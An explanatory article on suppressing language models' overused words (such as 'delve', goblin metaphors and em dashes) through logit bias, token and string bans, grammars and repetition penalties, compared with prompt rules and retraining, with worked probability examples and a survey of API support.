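# Banning words at decoding time to remove a language model's trained word habits, compared with prompt rules and retraining

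## What is a trained word habit, and where can it be stopped?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on one. People who read a lot of chatbot output soon notice that certain things keep recurring, such as the verb "delve", a heroine named Elara, or goblins in an answer about ovens. A word habit is a word, phrase or construction that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. These habits come from training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues any given text. Someone who wants to remove a habit can write an instruction against it, change the weights, or forbid the words while the model is generating its answer. The last method requires no change to the instructions or the weights, and its limits depend on how a model generates text.

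### From text to tokens and back

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark that the model reads and writes as one unit. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer ones tend to be split into several. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to suppress overused phrases, gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may cut into "cat" and "atonic". Tokenizers differ between model families, so the same word can be one token in one model and three in another.

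Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. OpenAI explains training with the half-finished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which The Indian Express quoted in *ChatGPT's goblin problem*. Suppose only three tokens could fill the gap, with invented logits of 5 for "right", 3 for "around" and 1 for "back". Softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. Removing "right" would raise "around" to about 88%, because the remaining probabilities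 are scaled up to total 1 while keeping the same proportions to each other.

The sampler, the part of the software that picks the token, then draws one at random according to these probabilities. (A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw a less probable token; at zero, it always takes the token with the highest logit.) The new token joins the context, the model computes logits for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. In ordinary generation, if the sampler has drawn "cat", the model has to continue from "cat". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on models' overuse of a rhetorical figure of self-correction, points out that a model cannot retract a token once it has committed to it.

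At decoding time, a word habit is a set of token probabilities that are somewhat too high. Even small probabilities can make a habit noticeable. A token with a 0.1% chance at every step would appear at least once in about half of all 700-token answers.

### Measuring a habit

The usual measure is an overuse ratio, which Paech and colleagues write as

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

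or the frequency of a pattern $p$ in model text divided by its frequency in human text. They had gemma-3-12b, a fairly small open model from Google, write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts collected on Reddit. For single words they compared the results with a word-frequency database, and for phrases with a collection of Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. "Elara" came up 85,513 times as often as in human text, and "unsettlingly" 3,833 times as often. The phrase "heart hammered ribs" came up 1,192 times as often (it looks clipped because the researchers removed small function words before counting).

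Ratios that large need careful reading. Human writers hardly ever use the name Elara, so the denominator is tiny, and the single-word comparison sets a model writing fiction against a database that isn't all fiction. The phrase figures are a fairer comparison. A ratio also doesn't show how often readers will meet the word. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) tracked words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and reports both the ratio and the gap between a word's actual and predicted frequency. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the earlier trend predicted, but it was still rare. The much more common "potential" had only a modest ratio, but its gap was 5.2% of all abstracts.

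From such gaps, Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) refined the method, applied it to the full text of open-access papers and estimated 89% for December 2025. Their estimate assumes that human word use kept following its 2018–2022 linear trend through the end of 2025, and they concede that this assumption gets weaker each year. Even if the true share is much lower, the models' word habits are now visible in the scientific literature.

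Frequency alone does not make a habit. A pump manual, for example, has to keep mentioning the pump. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review with an evidence cutoff of 1 October 2026, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Need is harder to measure than frequency, but Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tried to measure it for the Mandarin counterpart of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. The researchers then sorted 307 of the models' uses with a decision tree based, roughly, on whether anything in the context had raised X and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. They found that 1.3% of the uses were wrong, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 45.9% served a purpose.

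About a third of the human uses were also unneeded contrasts, though the human sample had only 33 cases. A language model labeled the models' uses, and the researchers audited the labels. Given the 45.9% figure, banning the construction outright would remove almost as many good uses as unneeded ones.

No single list of words fits every model. Paech and colleagues found that overused words and phrases are similar within a model family and differ between families. However, models from different companies do share some word preferences. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

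### How the goblins got in

One trained word habit is unusually well documented because OpenAI, whose training produced it, investigated the cause and published its findings. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's models began with GPT-5.1 to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, whatever the subject. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists several examples collected by users, including a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

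OpenAI first measured the habit after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

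Mentions of creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed where they were coming from. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins roughly 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions explain some of this, since they ask for playful language that undercuts pretension, but the part OpenAI published doesn't mention any creatures.

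OpenAI found the rest of the explanation in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the weights shift so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The company had meant to reward a playful manner, and mentions of goblins happened to score well as evidence of it.

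That explains the goblins in Nerdy answers. OpenAI applied the reward only to those answers, but the creatures also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen the personality. The company tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from Nerdy answers to other answers, and suspects that later training on the model's own answers that mentioned goblins contributed to the spread.

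Only OpenAI could collect this evidence, and it describes no controlled comparison in which it trained the same model without the suspect reward. The two curves could have risen together for some other reason. Still, the concentration in one personality, the bias in that personality's reward and the parallel rise elsewhere all fit the explanation that the reward taught the habit and the habit then spread. No rival explanation so far covers all three. OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests transfer.

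The case also shows why it helps to separate a word habit from the trait behind it, meaning the disposition in the weights that produces the habit and perhaps other behaviour. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Training had evidently strengthened something broader than the word "goblin", so counting uses of that word measures only part of it.

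### Does preference training explain the other habits?

No such inside account exists for most overused words, so outside researchers have to work from the models that companies release. They mainly suspect preference training, which belongs to the same stage of development as the goblin reward. A model first learns to predict text in bulk. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that they usually train it on preferences. In the best-known version, described in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, people rank alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If raters even slightly prefer answers containing "intricate", either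 method could turn that preference into a habit.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT overused, and examined possible causes. The words were far rarer in the text collections they checked than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which counts against the idea that the model simply reproduces patterns in its training text. They also tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with fine-tuning and preference training and one without. The version without this training predicted human and ChatGPT-written abstracts about equally well, whereas the version with it predicted the ChatGPT ones clearly better. An experiment in which 201 people chose between abstracts with and without the words was inconclusive, partly because readers seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

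In a larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and finished versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's output and 51.4 times in the finished version's. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire for rating, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length that differed in how many of the suspect words they contained. The raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, though in pairs containing "nuanced" they favored the one with fewer. The overall preference is small, but Juzek and Ward's hypothesis requires only a small one, since training adds it up over a great many comparisons.

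The comparison of base and finished models is the weak point, since finished models have also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward set that step aside because nobody had shown it to cause overuse. Parikh has since produced evidence that it can. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, publish a copy after each stage of training, so Parikh could ask every copy 200 times to pick a word. The base model never answered "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, the word made up 14% of answers, and the two later stages cut it to 7% and then 2%. Word frequency does not explain the choice either. Of the 122 different words that the 105 models gave, "serendipity" ranks 113th by how common it is in ordinary text. This is a counterexample to a simple explanation based on preferences, but it is not enough to replace that explanation, because one-word answers are very different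 from prose and two smaller models in the same test never produced "serendipity" at any stage.

Peng and colleagues found signs of both causes. The Mandarin construction they studied became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five open model families they examined, and more frequent still after preference training in the two families that had published a version from that stage. In two public preference datasets, the preferred answers contained the construction 14.7% and 26.5% more often than the rejected ones. Yet ten of the twelve open models they tested used it less often than human writers do. Use of the construction therefore rose with training in the open models, but they did not reproduce the excess seen in commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

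I think preference training and supervised fine-tuning are both likely contributors to a model's word habits, and how much each contributes may well differ from word to word.

 
Wu and colleagues likewise describe the mechanism as unsettled, and they found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

### Three places to step in

Whichever stage of training produced a habit, the model generates text in the same way. It receives a prompt, its weights turn the context into logits, and the sampler draws a token. The habit can be stopped at any of these steps.

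The first is the prompt. A prompt rule is a written instruction not to use certain words or subjects, such as the line against goblins that OpenAI added to Codex. It works by becoming part of the context from which the model computes its logits.

The second place to stop the habit is the choice of token. Software can keep a forbidden word out of the output by changing the logits just before the sampler draws a token, or by rejecting a token it has drawn. Neither method changes the prompt or the weights.

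The third place to stop a habit is in the weights. Retraining covers any change to the weights that aims to remove a habit, from a small fine-tune to a new training run like the one for which OpenAI dropped its goblin-friendly reward. It changes the logits that the model computes.

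## How does a token ban work, and which models allow one?

The simplest way to change a model's logits before the sampler draws a token is to add a fixed number, called a logit bias, to a chosen token's logit at every step of generation. A token ban is a logit bias so negative that the sampler in effect never picks the token. Developers set the bias on their own server or through an API, which lets their programs send prompts to a model and receive answers. ChatGPT's chat interface doesn't offer this setting.

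### What a bias does to the probabilities

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, so adding $b$ to a logit multiplies that token's share by $e^b$ before softmax scales everything to total 1. If the token had probability $p$, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

The token's odds against any other token change by exactly $e^b$. The odds among the other tokens stay as they were.

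In this invented example, a model has written "The bug was a little", and each candidate for the next word happens to be a single token. The columns give the probabilities under different biases on "goblin".

| Next token | No bias | −1 | −5 | −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goblin | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.00 |
| gremlin | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| mistake | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| typo | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
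| all others | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A bias of −1 multiplies the probability of "goblin" by 0.37, reducing it from 0.40 to about 0.15. The probabilities now add up to only 0.75, and dividing each by that total raises "goblin" to 0.20. A bias of −5 reduces its probability to about one in 220. A bias of −100 reduces it to around $10^{-44}$, which in practice bans the word.

The ban removes 0.40 of the probability at this step, which is called the banned mass. "Gremlin", the most likely of the remaining tokens, gains the most, so a ban meant to reduce mentions of creatures in bug reports has made one of them more likely. Banning both words raises the banned mass to 0.65 and makes "mistake" the most likely token, at 0.43. The calculation doesn't use the words' meanings, so the most likely replacement is whichever token the model had already ranked next.

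The effect of a moderate bias depends on how sure the model was of the word. If a user asks for the singular of "goblins", the model might give "goblin" a probability of 0.999. A bias of −5 would only lower that to 0.87, whereas the same bias almost eliminated the word in the bug report. A moderate bias therefore works as a crude soft ban, which makes a word less likely but lets it through where the model has no good alternative. A bias of −100 effectively blocks the word even then, because its odds before the ban would have to exceed $e^{95}$ to 1 for it to keep even a 1% chance.

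At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the token with the highest logit, so a bias has no effect unless it changes which token that is. In the example, the logit for "goblin" is higher than the logit for "gremlin" by $\ln(0.40/0.25)$, or 0.47. A bias of −0.4 on "goblin" would therefore change nothing, but a bias of −0.5 would replace every "goblin" at that point with "gremlin".

Developers can send values from −100 to 100, according to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's API services. OpenAI says that values between −1 and 1 slightly change how likely a token is, while −100 bans the token and 100 forces the model to choose it. In one of three examples on a separate help page, OpenAI stopped a model from completing "Once upon a" with "time". This required banning two tokens, because "time" with a space in front of it is a different token from "time" without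 one. The model instead continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", as in the opening line of Poe's "The Raven".

In the second case, a recipe writer without a pot bans "pot", and OpenAI suggests that the recipe might then call for a saucepan. The third case uses a positive bias to get "microwave" into recipes. A bias of 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, often failed to produce the word. A bias of 10 (about 22,000 times) produced it too often, and OpenAI settled on 5 (about 148 times). Because the scale is exponential, people who set a bias by hand usually need some trial and error.

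The setting takes token numbers rather than text, so a developer has to run the word through the model's own tokenizer to find its number. A list prepared for one model family can ban unrelated tokens in another. The list also has to include every token that can begin the word, which is harder than it sounds (see the next section).

### Banning a sequence of tokens

A token ban works poorly on a word that the tokenizer splits, because banning one piece also affects other words built with it. If the tokenizer splits "goblin" into "gob" and "lin", a ban on "gob" would also affect "gobble". Token bans work even less well on phrases, because banning "heart" to remove one cliché about hammering hearts would block the word throughout a novel.

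A string ban is a rule against a sequence of characters or tokens. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used one to keep words such as "wait" and "hmm" out of the working that two small models write before they answer. Their version holds a list $\mathcal{S}$ of forbidden token sequences. Sequence $j$ has length $L_j$ and consists of the tokens $s_1^{(j)}, \ldots, s_{L_j}^{(j)}$. At step $t$, when the model has already written $y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}$, the software collects every token that would complete a forbidden sequence:

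$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{\, s_{L_j}^{(j)} \;:\; \mathbf{s}^{(j)} \in \mathcal{S},\;\; y_{t-L_j+1:t-1} = s_{1:L_j-1}^{(j)} \,\}$$

It then gives those tokens a logit of minus infinity and leaves the others alone:

$$z_v' = -\infty \;\text{ if } v \text{ is in } \mathcal{B}_t, \qquad z_v' = z_v \;\text{ otherwise}$$

In Yu and colleagues' example, the tokenizer splits "Alternatively" into tokens 201, 305 and 412. The software blocks 412 only when the text ends in 201 followed by 305, and it lifts the block at the next step. A one-token sequence has no earlier tokens to match, so the block applies at every step and the formula reduces to an ordinary token ban. The one difference is that minus infinity makes the probability exactly zero, while −100 makes it negligible.

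A rule against a sequence of tokens blocks only the last one, when the earlier ones are already in the text. A model that has written "gob" as the start of "goblin" then has to continue with something else. Later sections cover the damage this can cause and describe samplers that go back to the start of the phrase and choose again.

### Grammars and repetition penalties

Constrained sampling defines what a model may write, instead of listing what it may not. The developer supplies a rule that the whole text must fit, and the software allows only tokens that can still lead to a text that fits. The rule is usually a grammar or a regular expression, which is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. If the pattern allows only "yes" or "no", the first token can be "yes", "no" or the beginning of either, and the software masks all other tokens. After "y", it allows only tokens that continue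 toward "yes". The mask works as it does in Yu and colleagues' method, except that the software recomputes it from the rule at each step.

An API can guarantee a format this way. A developer can give OpenAI a JSON schema, which describes the fields a structured answer must have, and the model's answer will match it. OpenAI also accepts grammars and regular expressions, but applies them to the input the model writes for a developer's software tool, not to its prose.

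In principle, a regular expression can describe all texts that do not contain "goblin". Because the pattern works on characters, it would block the word however the tokenizer split it, unlike a ban on token IDs. But it would block the word only at the final "n", since "gobli" is still allowed.

Repetition penalties look like a closer fit for word habits than they are. OpenAI has two, each with a range from −2 to 2. The frequency penalty grows with each use of a token in the text so far, while the presence penalty depends only on whether the token has appeared at all. In the usual formulation, a token that has appeared $n_i$ times gets the logit

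$$z_i' = z_i - f\,n_i - q\,[n_i > 0]$$

where $f$ is the frequency penalty, $q$ is the presence penalty and the bracket equals 1 once the token has appeared and 0 before that. With $f$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 0, an answer that already contains "goblin" twice lowers its logit by 1, which in the earlier example would take it from 0.40 to 0.20.

However, a repetition penalty starts its count from zero in each new text, so it doesn't lower the probability of the first "goblin". If a model has a habit of using the word once in each of a thousand answers, the penalty changes none of them. It does penalize words that a text has to repeat, such as "pump" in a pump manual. The penalty is meant to stop a model from getting stuck in a loop.

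### Letting data set the bias

In the methods described so far, a person chooses both the words and the size of the bias. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, instead learn a bias for the entire vocabulary at once. The software adds this list of numbers (128,000 for a Llama model) to the logits at every step and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

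The method needs a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The unmodified model answers $N$ training questions, and the software picks $P$ random positions in each answer. For each token $y$ in the vocabulary it then computes

$$\hat{Z}(y) = \frac{1}{NP} \sum \frac{\mathbf{1}\{y_t = y\}\; e^{r/\tau}}{\pi_0(y \mid x, y_{1:t-1})}$$

The sum runs over the sampled positions, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y_t = y\}$ keeps only those where the model produced $y$. Each contributes according to the reward $r$ of the answer it came from, and $\tau$ sets how much differences in reward matter. The denominator is the probability the model gave to $y$ at that point, given the question $x$ and the text so far. Without it, common tokens would score high just because they are frequent. The bias is the logarithm of the sum of $\hat{Z}(y)$ and a small constant, shifted so that the biases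 average zero. The constant keeps tokens with little evidence close to a common baseline.

The learned bias raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. Cohen and colleagues also tried a reward for brevity, which is closer to a matter of style. With that reward, the bias shortened the average Llama answer from 941 tokens to 864, mainly by favoring tokens that end an answer and suppressing tokens used in explanations and derivations. Fine-tuning the same model reduced the average to 466 tokens. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the learned bias had practically no effect.

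This approach is attractive for word habits because nobody has to list the tokens or guess their bias values. The reward could be based on how often the model uses its habitual words, though Cohen and colleagues did not try such a reward.

Their analysis also shows that a fixed list of biases can exactly reproduce the ideal correction to the logits only if that correction is the same in every context, apart from a constant that softmax cancels out. Formatting and stopping come fairly close to meeting this condition, but "goblin" does not, because the right bias on it is strongly negative in an answer about ovens and zero in an answer about folklore. This limit applies to hand-written bans as well as to biases learned from data.

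A simpler way to get a bias from data is to count words. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) compared how often each token occurs in, for example, polite and impolite text, and turned the difference into a score that discounts rare tokens. At each step, their software adds a fixed bonus to the highest-scoring tokens among the model's top candidates, so it never boosts a word that the model rates as unlikely. When they steered the same Llama model toward a chosen level of politeness, the output matched the target 77% of the time, compared with 57% for a prompt. The comparison favors their method because they used the base version of the model, which isn't trained to follow instructions.

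An and colleagues use word counts to promote words, but the same counts could set a bias that suppresses them. A bias equal to minus the natural logarithm of a word's overuse ratio would divide the word's odds by that ratio. For "unsettlingly", with a ratio of 3,833, the bias would be about −8.3. This estimate is rough because it treats the word as one token and assumes that the model overuses it equally everywhere. Still, it suggests that −100 is far stronger than most habits require, and a smaller bias would allow the word in the few places where a human writer would use it.

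### Who can set a bias in late 2026

At OpenAI, support for token bans depends on the model. The logit bias setting is part of Chat Completions, the older of the company's two main services for generating text. OpenAI warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. A developer who compiled a table of the GPT-5 series in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wrote that reasoning models "generally allow no sampling parameters". The developer noted an exception for GPT-5.2, which accepts temperature and a related setting when reasoning is off.

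It is less clear whether OpenAI's current models allow a token ban. In its developer guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and several other settings from their requests unless reasoning is off, but it doesn't mention logit bias. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to turn it off. Developers therefore have no documented assurance that a word ban will work on OpenAI's strongest models.

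The settings that OpenAI tells developers to remove include the one that returns the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Cohen and colleagues' method needs those probabilities, so it can't be used to learn a bias for GPT-6 with reasoning on.

The safest choices for a token ban are older models that answer without reasoning. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI still listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with no shutdown date for their main versions, while many other models from the same period had one. However, OpenAI recommends its newer service, Responses, for new projects, and some GPT-6 models can use software tools only through it. As of 2025, Responses did not accept a logit bias.

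OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra may reuse phrases from one session to the next. The remedy in its guide is a prompt rule against "slop" that lists "delve", "foster" and "leverage", among others.

As of 2025, neither Anthropic's API for Claude nor Google's API for Gemini let developers set a logit bias on individual tokens, though both could make an answer follow a JSON schema and Google's also had repetition penalties. Some providers restricted logit bias for security reasons after researchers showed in 2024 that, combined with the probabilities an API returns, it could help outsiders reconstruct part of a model's weights.

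None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because whoever runs the server also runs the sampler and can edit the logits. Cohen and colleagues list several programs and services that document a logit bias setting, including llama.cpp and LM Studio, which run models on a personal computer, and the hosting company Fireworks AI. They applied their own learned biases in vLLM, a widely used server program.

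The programs differ in what they do with more than one token:

- vLLM accepts a list of "bad words" and blocks the last token of each when the text is about to complete it, which is the rule that Yu and colleagues use.
- Hugging Face's Transformers, a Python library for running models, can do the same, and it can also apply a milder bias to a sequence in place of a ban.
- llama.cpp accepts a string as well as a token number, but it then biases every token in the string separately. Banning a phrase this way bans each of its pieces throughout the text. It also supports grammars.
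- KoboldCpp, a program popular with people who write fiction with local models, can ban whole phrases by going back and choosing again.

A person who runs a model at home can control its wording more precisely than a company that pays for the strongest model available.

### Bans that had no effect

Developers have complained for years that a bias of −100 had no effect. In *JSON Response + logit_bias*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer tried to stop a GPT-4 preview model from using the phrase "garnered high praise" by banning all five tokens in it, but the answer still contained the exact phrase. OpenAI later scheduled that model for shutdown in March 2026.

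Another developer replied that the list was incomplete. It included "gar", the token that begins "garnered" at the start of a text, but not " garnered" with a leading space, which is a separate token. With that token and a few others banned, an older model answered a question about the origin of "garnered high praise" by discussing "gathered high praise" instead. The same developer added that one GPT-4 preview model ignored the bias on requests for JSON, but that this was not the model in question.

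I don't think the missing token explains the whole failure. It accounts for "garnered", but the five tokens should have covered "high" and "praise", and both still appeared. The developer who had complained reported that the advice did not work.

Another thread on the forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, suggests a different explanation. A developer posted code for a GPT-5 chat model with a comment that the bias works only if temperature is 0 or 1 and top_p is 1. (The top_p setting limits the draw to the most probable tokens, and 1 removes the limit.) With any other values, by this account, the API accepts the bias but ignores it. The developer who wanted to ban "garnered high praise" had set the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5, which would fit this explanation. But the code in the reply banned the word with top_p set to 0.001, so the older models can't all have followed the same rule.

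If a banned word still appears, either the token list is missing a spelling or the API never applied the bias. Setting one token's bias to +100 is a quick way to tell which, because the model should then repeat that token endlessly, whatever other spellings exist. Some developers tried this on GPT-4o and got a normal answer, which suggests the API had not applied the bias.

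## Why do banned words come back in other spellings?

A banned word can still appear even when the API applies the ban correctly, because the ban covers a single token ID and what readers see as one word corresponds to several tokens. A complete ban has to cover all of them without blocking pieces that other words need, but simple lists tend to miss some forms or block too much.

### One word, many tokens

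Most current models use a kind of tokenizer called byte-pair encoding, and *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how its vocabulary is built. The algorithm starts with single bytes (an English letter is one byte). It finds the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. It treats a space like any other character, so if "time" is common both after a space and at the start of a line, each version gets its own token.

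"Goblin" can be singular or plural, with or without a space in front, and in lower case, with an initial capital or in all capitals. That makes 12 forms, not counting those with punctuation attached. The common forms may be single tokens, while the tokenizer splits the rest into several.

An early example comes from Latitude, the company behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, GPT-3 has one token for "Paris" and another for " Paris" with a leading space, but splits the rarer " paris" into " par" and "is". Latitude asked the model for the capital of "france", in lower case, at temperature zero. " Paris" had a probability of 41% and " par" had 13%. With a bias of −1 on " Paris", it was still slightly more likely than " par", at 20% to 18%. With a bias of −10, the model answered " paris". Latitude had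 to suppress " par" as well to stop the model from naming the city, and the answer then became "France is a country".

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-3.5-turbo Does Not register logit_bias*, describes a similar case. A developer tried OpenAI's "Once upon a" example but banned only the form of "time" without a leading space, and the word still appeared. A chat model starts its answer as a new message, so the first word has no space before it. With "time" blocked in that position, the model repeated the "a" from the prompt and then wrote " time" with a leading space, which the developer had not banned. " time" is an extremely likely token after "Once upon a", which is enough to explain the result.

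A ban list can also easily contain the wrong token IDs. The thread gives 1712 and 892 as the two tokens for "time" in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while OpenAI's help page gives 2435 and 640 in sample code that names the same model. The help page's numbers seem to belong to an older tokenizer. If so, anyone who copies the code will ban two unrelated tokens instead of "time".

Punctuation adds more forms. *squash the em-dash* (2025), a short script by Sam Paech, the first author of *Antislop*, bans the em dash in a version of GPT-4o with a list of 54 token numbers. Forty of the tokens contain an em dash. In 23 of them, the dash is joined to the following word, as in "—and", "—the" and "—including". Others join it to a period, a closing bracket, a quotation mark or a line break, and one is a row of 16 dashes. A developer who banned only the plain dash, with and without a space, would leave 38 other tokens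 that produce one.

The remaining 14 tokens contain other marks. Eleven have an en dash, the shorter line in "1939–1945", and three have a horizontal bar, a rare character that looks much like an em dash. Banning them blocks the obvious substitutes, but the model then has to write date ranges with a hyphen. An em dash is three bytes long, and a byte-pair vocabulary includes every single byte, so the model could still in principle build the dash from its bytes. That is very unlikely, because the tokenizer never produces such a sequence from training text.

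### How AI Dungeon built its ban lists

Latitude let players ban words from their stories. Some banned "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character was killed. The software searched GPT-3's roughly 50,000 tokens for any that matched the whole word, ignoring capitals and a leading space, and gave each match a bias of −100. It found three matches for "suddenly": " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". The lower-case form without a space has no token of its own.

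The search finds only exact matches, so it misses the same word with other endings. A ban on "goblin" would not include a token for " goblins". Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 machine translation study by Jon and colleagues, in which models produced slightly different spellings and closely related forms of the banned words.

OpenAI accepted biases for at most 300 tokens in one request, enough for a hundred words at three tokens each. Paech's em dash list alone would use almost a fifth of that limit. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, four times as many as GPT-3's, which leaves more room for fused tokens such as "—including".

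If a banned word had no single token, Latitude's software lowered the probability of the word's first token, such as " par" for " paris". Latitude conceded that this could also keep out acceptable but rare words, and said it was working on the tradeoff.

### Bans that hit innocent words

Banning a word's first token mostly blocks other words that are rare, because common words usually have tokens of their own. If " party" is a single token, a ban on " par" doesn't affect it. But the first token can itself be a common word. In Paech and colleagues' example, banning the first token of "catatonic" also blocks "cat".

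Searching for a banned word anywhere inside a token catches more variants, but it also catches more unrelated words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, built a ban list this way and had to remove "Ohio" by hand because it contains "oh". Their keywords also included "any" and "now", which occur inside "company" and "know".

The most extreme case comes from *Don't Say It!* (2026), in which language models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using certain other words. One method fixed its ban list before the model started to write. It reduced each forbidden word to its stem and blocked every token that began with the stem or formed the beginning of it. One forbidden phrase contained *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"). The method treated these as forbidden words too and blocked 2,171 tokens, including common Italian prepositions and articles, *larghezza*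 ("width") and the English word "permitting".

The study's other method checks each word after the model writes it, instead of banning tokens in advance, and intervenes only if the word matches a forbidden form. The tokens *per* and *la* therefore stay available. The check can distinguish "oh" from "Ohio" because it examines the finished text instead of predicting it from a token.

### The same word in smaller pieces

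Even if a list contains every single-token form of a word, the model could still spell the word with smaller tokens that aren't on the list. Zheng and colleagues give the example of " cat", which can be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at". A string of $n$ characters can be split into tokens in up to $2^{n-1}$ ways, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary. For " goblin", which has seven characters including the space, the maximum is 64.

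The split that the tokenizer produces is called the canonical one. Other splits of the same text never occur in training data, but a model can still generate them because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. They count hundreds of possible splits for the string "Hello, world".

In ordinary generation, alternative ways of splitting a text into tokens hardly matter. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the probability of a text in its canonical split is very close to its total probability over all splits. When Zheng and colleagues gave chat models prompts in unusual splits, the models still answered in canonical tokens.

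*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how much having its own token raises a string's probability. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens in a fixed order and stops at an arbitrary number, such as 32,000. The paper compares strings just before and just after this cutoff. They are about equally common, but those before it are single tokens and those after it are split in two. A sudden drop in probability at the cutoff therefore measures the effect of the split. Comparing common words with rare ones would not isolate this effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

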